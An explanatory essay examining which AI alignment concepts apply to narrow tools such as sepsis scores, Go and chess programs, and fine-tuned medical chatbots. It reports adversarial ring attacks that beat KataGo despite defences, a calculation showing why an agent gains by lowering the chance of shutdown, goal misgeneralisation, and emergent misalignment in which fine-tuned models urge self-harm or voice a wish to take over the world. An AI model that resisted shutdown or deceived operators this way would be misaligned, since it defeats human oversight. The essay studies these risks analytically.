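An objective is misspecified when it fails to capture what people want, so that a system can do harm by doing well on it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists misspecification as one of two general ways that training an AI to maximise a reward could make it a misaligned agent. The concept requires only an objective that can differ from what people want, so it applies fully to narrow tools. The software that predicted patients' costs instead of their health is as clear an example as any involving an agent.

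Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The law applies only when a measure stands in for the real goal and something pushes that measure up, such as a program searching for molecules or contestants trying to win a prize. A tool that only scores the cases it receives doesn't push its scores up, but the people around it can.

Goodhart's law applies to narrow tools whenever someone has a reason to optimise their output, even if the tools themselves have no goals. Suppose a sepsis score counts antibiotics as a sign of sepsis, and a hospital starts paying bonuses to wards whose patients have low scores. Staff can lower the scores by delaying antibiotics. If they do, the score becomes a worse measure and patients get worse care, although the model hasn't changed.

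### When the objective is exact

Real failures often combine a poor objective with unfamiliar inputs, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes. These causes can be separated in the board game Go, where two players place stones and capture each other's by surrounding them. Developers want a Go program to win, and they can measure whether it does because the rules define exactly who has won.

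Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength, without playing Go well in the ordinary sense. In its main trick, the adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then captures the ring. KataGo responds too late to save it. Human experts can learn the trick and use it without a computer, and *Adversarial policies in Go* lists five other superhuman programs that are vulnerable to it.

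KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its developer, commenting on the forum post *Beyond the Board*, explains that such rings of stones rarely occur in those games, so the network has too little data to learn them well, and what it learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over. This is an example of failure under changed conditions, which can happen to any system that learned from a limited range of examples, even one with a perfect objective. The concept therefore applies to every narrow tool that learns from data.

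The comparison is imperfect because KataGo faced an opponent looking for its faults, whereas a weather model does not. Most tools will encounter something like the ring only by accident, and perhaps never. But a program that searches for promising molecules is in effect searching for faults in its scoring model, much as the adversary did with KataGo.

Go should also be an easy place to build a defence, since the programs are far stronger than people and the attack is simple enough to explain to a beginner. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

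- **Training on known attacks.** From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its practice games from positions with rings. Later networks defended well against the original adversary. A retrained adversary still won 56% of its games against a network from May 2024, even when KataGo ran a search of 65,536 steps before each move. (A search of 64 steps is enough for superhuman play.)
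- **Repeated attack and defence.** The researchers trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. The final network lost only a few percent of its games to the earlier adversaries, but a new one beat it 81% of the time when it searched 512 steps. Training that adversary took less than 5% of the computing power used for the defended network.
- **A different kind of network.** They replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up a picture of the board from small patches, with a transformer, the design behind most language models. It lost to ring attacks too.

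The three defences make new attacks harder to find, and more search usually helps, but none of the defences stopped a newly trained adversary. The KataGo project released another strong network in March 2026, but its strength in ordinary games is not evidence that it can resist these attacks, because the networks that lost were also superhuman.

One adversary found a different weakness, involving a rule against repeating an earlier board position. KataGo gives up two stones in a line of play that relies on capturing one back, which the rule forbids. The developer found that the network's predictions in these positions were the same under every version of the rule. The rule almost never matters, so the network had apparently learned to ignore it. Co-folding models fail in a similar way when they leave a molecule in a destroyed pocket. In both cases, a small change to a familiar input reverses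 the right answer, but the model's output stays the same.

### Outputs that are hard to check

Alignment researchers also worry about outputs that experts can't readily judge. If developers train a system on experts' approval, they reward answers that look right but may be wrong. This problem can arise with a narrow tool, because it requires only a task on which human judgement is unreliable or slow.

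How serious this problem is depends on where the labels come from. If developers train a breast-screening model to reproduce radiologists' opinions, it will learn the mistakes that radiologists share, and the same radiologists will probably approve of the result. If they train it on which women later developed cancer, the labels can correct those mistakes. Most narrow scientific tools allow some check of this kind.

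That outside check fails if the prediction affects the outcome. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage disease. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model gives them a poor prognosis and the centre stops treating them, even though fast-growing tumours are the ones that respond to radiotherapy.

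Suppose the centre has 100 patients of each type, and radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours but doubles survival for fast-growing ones.

| | Slow-growing: survive six months | Fast-growing: survive six months | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model: everyone treated | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
| After the model: only slow-growing treated | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

For a model that sorts patients into just two groups, the AUROC is the average of two shares: the survivors to whom it gave the better prognosis, and the deaths among patients to whom it gave the worse one. Before the change, these were 60 of 100 and 60 of 100. Afterwards they are 60 of 80 and 80 of 120, so

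$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{60}{80}+\frac{80}{120}\right)\approx 0.71$$

Twenty more patients have died and the model's AUROC has risen, so an evaluator who looked only at that score would call the model a success.

A calibration check would detect the problem at first, because the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 20% did. But if the centre retrained the model on its new records, the model would correctly predict 20%. Treating these patients would then look even more futile, and the recent records would contain no evidence of what radiotherapy could have done for them.

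Conversely, a model can become less accurate because doctors use it to help patients. Suppose a model divides 200 patients into 100 at high risk of a heart attack, of whom 30 would have one without treatment, and 100 at low risk, of whom 10 would. Doctors give the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk. This prevents 15 heart attacks, but the AUROC falls from about 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' risks are now closer. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might withdraw the model even though it was helping to prevent heart attacks.

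Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it can't have improved their treatment decisions. It either changed no treatment or changed it only for patients for whom treatment made no difference. Good calibration after release is therefore an ambiguous sign for a model meant to guide treatment. It is still desirable for a weather forecast, because the forecast doesn't change the weather.

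The proofs assume that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, and that doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' simulations, harmful models with a rising AUROC appeared across a range of plausible treatment effects. The problem therefore doesn't need extreme conditions, but the simulations don't measure how often it occurs in hospitals.

This kind of harm does not require the model to have a goal. The model learned from old records and was never rewarded for patients' deaths, so even the consequence-invariant training that Bengio and colleagues propose would not rule out the harm. A self-fulfilling prediction requires only that people act on it and that their actions affect the outcome, so the concept applies to most medical tools that guide treatment.

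The best remedy van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest is a trial that randomly gives some doctors access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. Developers can also predict each patient's outcome with and without treatment, which is closer to what the cancer centre needed to know. This requires data on comparable patients who did and didn't receive the treatment, which a centre won't have if it has always treated everyone.

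### Deception, power and shutdown

Deception, in the sense that worries alignment researchers, means causing someone to believe something false because the belief serves the system's goals. This requires the system to have goals and some representation of what the other person believes. A co-folding model that assigns high confidence to a misplaced molecule misleads a biologist but doesn't deceive her, because it represents nothing about her and has no goals that her mistake could serve.

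Power-seeking means gaining money, access or influence because these help with almost any goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) warns that systems which competently pursue the wrong goal may seek power and deceive their operators for this reason, and might prevent people from shutting them down. Power-seeking requires both a goal and actions that can gain power, and a program that returns one number per patient has neither.

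The incentive to resist shutdown follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose an agent's objective will reach the value *V* if it keeps running and *U* if people stop it, which they will do with probability *q*. The value it can expect is

$$(1-q)V+qU$$

Whenever *V* is larger than *U*, the agent does better by making *q* smaller, even if its objective is as harmless as delivering parcels. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that this incentive comes from whatever objective the system has actually acquired, even if its developers intended a different one.

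A weather model doesn't calculate how being switched off would affect its objective. Its training objective measured its errors on past weather, and switching the model off can't change those errors. It also has no way to compare a future in which it runs with one in which it doesn't. Hospitals do keep using poor tools for years, but the resistance to removing them comes from contracts, habits and staff.

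These three concepts therefore don't apply to narrow tools as people usually build them. Manipulation is a partial exception, because training can produce it without any plan, as in Drexler's example of an advisory system.

### A shortcut or a wrong goal?

It is harder to say whether goal misgeneralisation applies. The term describes a system that learned from a correct objective but competently does the wrong thing in a new situation. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it with a video game in which an agent runs past obstacles to reach a coin. The objective was correct, because the agent was rewarded for reaching the coin, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

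Their definition requires the agent to behave as if it had a goal. They compare two explanations of its path *τ* through the game. One supposes that the agent is maximising some reward, and the other that it is a mere device following a fixed rule. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent scores poorly in the new situation and, on average,

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)>p_{\text{device}}(\tau)$$

so the path is more probable if the agent has a goal. This definition is hard to apply to a diagnostic model. A long path around obstacles gives plenty of evidence about where an agent is heading, whereas a single number per patient gives almost none.

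*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a broader definition that covers any system that learns. A model meets this definition if its behaviour in the new situation fits some unintended task, and if it could do the intended task there after a little further training. It doesn't need to represent a goal internally or have anything like a desire. In one example, the researchers showed a language model ten sums, each with two unknown quantities that it had to ask about. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering correctly. It had apparently learned to ask at least one question before answering.

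Some medical shortcuts probably meet this broader definition. The clearest example is the collapsed-lung model that relies on chest tubes. On images of untreated patients, it would still be very good at detecting tubes, and a little training on suitable images might enable it to detect collapsed lungs. The pneumonia model that identified the hospital fits less well, because it also did part of its intended job within each hospital.

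People who regard such a shortcut as misalignment can point out that in both the game and the hospital, the training data didn't separate what the developers wanted from something easier that occurred alongside it. More varied data helps in both cases. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. They also note the resemblance and call both problems a form of "competent misgeneralization".

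The opposing view is that saying a diagnostic model has a "goal" only misleadingly suggests that it has a purpose. An agent with the wrong goal can use all its skills to reach very bad outcomes, and improving those skills may make matters worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of an agent that plans with a model of how the world works. If its estimate of what is valuable is biased, a better model of the world lets it plan more effectively for the wrong thing. A model that detects tubes in X-rays can't do this, because however good it gets at finding tubes, it still only returns a number for each X-ray.

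Both sides are partly right. These failures have the same cause in narrow tools and agents, so developers of narrow tools can learn from research on agents, but the danger differs because it depends on what the system can do in pursuit of the unintended task. "Error" is an adequate word for a diagnostic shortcut as long as nobody takes it to mean a random slip that more data of the same kind would remove.

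Some remedies for goal misgeneralization also apply to tools without goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares the usual way of training an agent, which maximises the average reward over all levels, with one that concentrates on the level where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. If the coin is in an unusual place in only one level in a thousand, an agent that ignores it loses at most 0.1% of the average reward, so the usual training may never correct the fault. The alternative focuses on that level, where ignoring the coin loses the whole reward. The paper proves that the usual training can leave the wrong goal in place even when it is near-optimal, and that minimising the worst-case shortfall prevents this. In experiments, existing methods for minimising the shortfall were more robust than the usual training but did not always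 find the ideal solution. The equivalent for a medical tool would be to judge it by its results at the hospital where it does worst instead of by its average.

### Search inside a network

Karnofsky's case for harmless tools assumes that training on a narrow task doesn't produce goal-directed planning inside the model. If a network learned to search for ways to reach a goal, which researchers call mesa-optimisation, a system people regard as a tool could contain something like an agent. The best evidence on this comes from chess and Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes.

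Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. Leela normally combines its network with a separate program that searches through possible moves. The researchers removed that program, so the network had to pick a move in a single calculation. They used about 22,500 difficult puzzles that it could still solve, and found three signs that it was looking ahead:

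- They replaced the network's internal activity for one square at a time with activity from a slightly altered board. Doing this to the square where the player's *following* move would land had an unusually large effect, enough to cut the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the unrelated squares would have cut it only to about 37%.
- One component carried information from the square of the later move back to the square of the immediate one. Setting a single number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million of its type, would have cut a 50% probability to 18% or less in over a tenth of the puzzles.
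- A simple program that read the network's internal activity could name the later move with 92% accuracy. On an untrained copy of the network it managed 15%.

They did not test whether the network compares several lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that it does, and that it can process positions up to seven moves ahead.

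This network's developers trained it on records of an earlier Leela's searches to predict which moves a search would favour. A network can therefore learn to look ahead just by learning to predict, without receiving a reward for winning.

Look-ahead does not always determine Leela's move, however. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found 8,648 puzzles in which the network reached the right move partway through its calculation but then switched to another, often a safer-looking one. Look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles, but a learned bias towards safer-looking moves overrode it. When the researchers weakened that bias, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. The search that supplies Leela's training targets would have put 93% of the weight on the right move, so the fault was in what the network had learned, as with the Go programs, and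 not in the objective.

The Sokoban evidence comes closer to full planning. Players can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. Their agent met all three conditions, although its developers had given it no explicit model of the game. The researchers could read its intended route for each box from its internal activity, watch it abandon a blocked route, and change its behaviour by altering the plan.

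*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in a similar network. The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route meets a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, making room for another route. Erasing the stored contents of 37 of the network's plan-carrying channels cut the share of levels solved by 41%, compared with 10.5% for 37 other channels. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found the same kind of structure in four more networks.

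So narrow training can produce internal search, and a developer can't rule it out just because the task is narrow. But both examples are games, where looking ahead is an obvious way to do well. A logistic regression that predicts sepsis is too simple to run a search, but a protein-structure network might run something like a search over possible shapes.

What a network searches over matters more than whether it searches. Leela looks ahead at chess moves, and the Sokoban agent plans how to move boxes. Research on these networks found no plans about anything beyond the board, such as developers or computers. To deceive people or resist shutdown, a network would have to include people and its own future in its search, and one that receives only chess positions has very little data from which to learn about either. Limited training data makes narrow tools fragile on unfamiliar inputs, but it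 also makes deception and resistance to shutdown less likely.

### Narrow training of a general model

That protection disappears when developers make a medical tool by fine-tuning a general language model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. The tool's latest training and intended use may be narrow, but it still has the original model's broad knowledge.

Emergent misalignment is the finding that fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad answer can make it behave badly in general. In the original experiment, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws, and it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) repeated this with wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, using 6,000 questions for each. Every set of wrong answers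 caused significant misalignment. Subtle errors, which are harder to catch when screening medical training data, caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

According to *Activation Oracles* (2025), models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of extreme sports may recommend self-harm or express a wish to take over the world. One explanation is that the model learns to play a malicious character who would give such advice, and then plays that character whatever the subject. A sepsis-scoring tool trained on wrong labels will give wrong scores, but it can't fail in this way because scores are all it produces.

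The effect does not always occur. *Activation Oracles* also reports on six models trained on an equal mix of bad advice and ordinary conversations. Only one, trained on risky financial advice, showed significant misalignment, in 18% of its answers (±8 points). Both models trained on bad medical advice showed almost none. A hospital's own data would presumably contain far fewer bad answers than the experiments used, so the risk from ordinary mistakes may be small.

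*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) describes tests of several changes to training, including mixing in safe data. None of them let the model learn the bad behaviour on the subject of the training data without some of it spreading to other subjects.

Emergent misalignment requires a model that already has broad abilities, so it applies to tools adapted from general models and not to those built from scratch for one task. Adapted tools can also represent their users and write about their own future, so it is reasonable to test them for deception. Buyers of a diagnostic assistant described as "narrow" should therefore ask whether it was adapted from a general model, and which one.

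The table applies each concept to a sepsis score built from scratch, a program that plays Go or chess, and a chatbot fine-tuned to give medical advice.

| Concept | What it requires | Sepsis score | Game program | Medical chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecified objective | An objective that can differ from what people want | Yes | No: winning is exact | Yes |
| Goodhart's law | A proxy and something that pushes it up | If people optimise the score | Only for its estimates of who is winning | Yes |
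| Failure under changed conditions | Learning from limited examples | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outputs that are hard to check | Slow or unreliable human judgement | Partly | No: the result settles it | Yes |
| Self-fulfilling prediction | People who act on the output and affect the outcome | Yes | No | Yes |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competent pursuit of an unintended task | Disputed | Possible | Possible |
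| Internal search | A network able to carry out a search | No | Found in chess | Possible |
| Emergent misalignment | Broad abilities before the narrow training | No | No | Possible |
| Deception, power-seeking, resistance to shutdown | A goal, and a representation of people or of its own future | No | Not outside the game | Possible |
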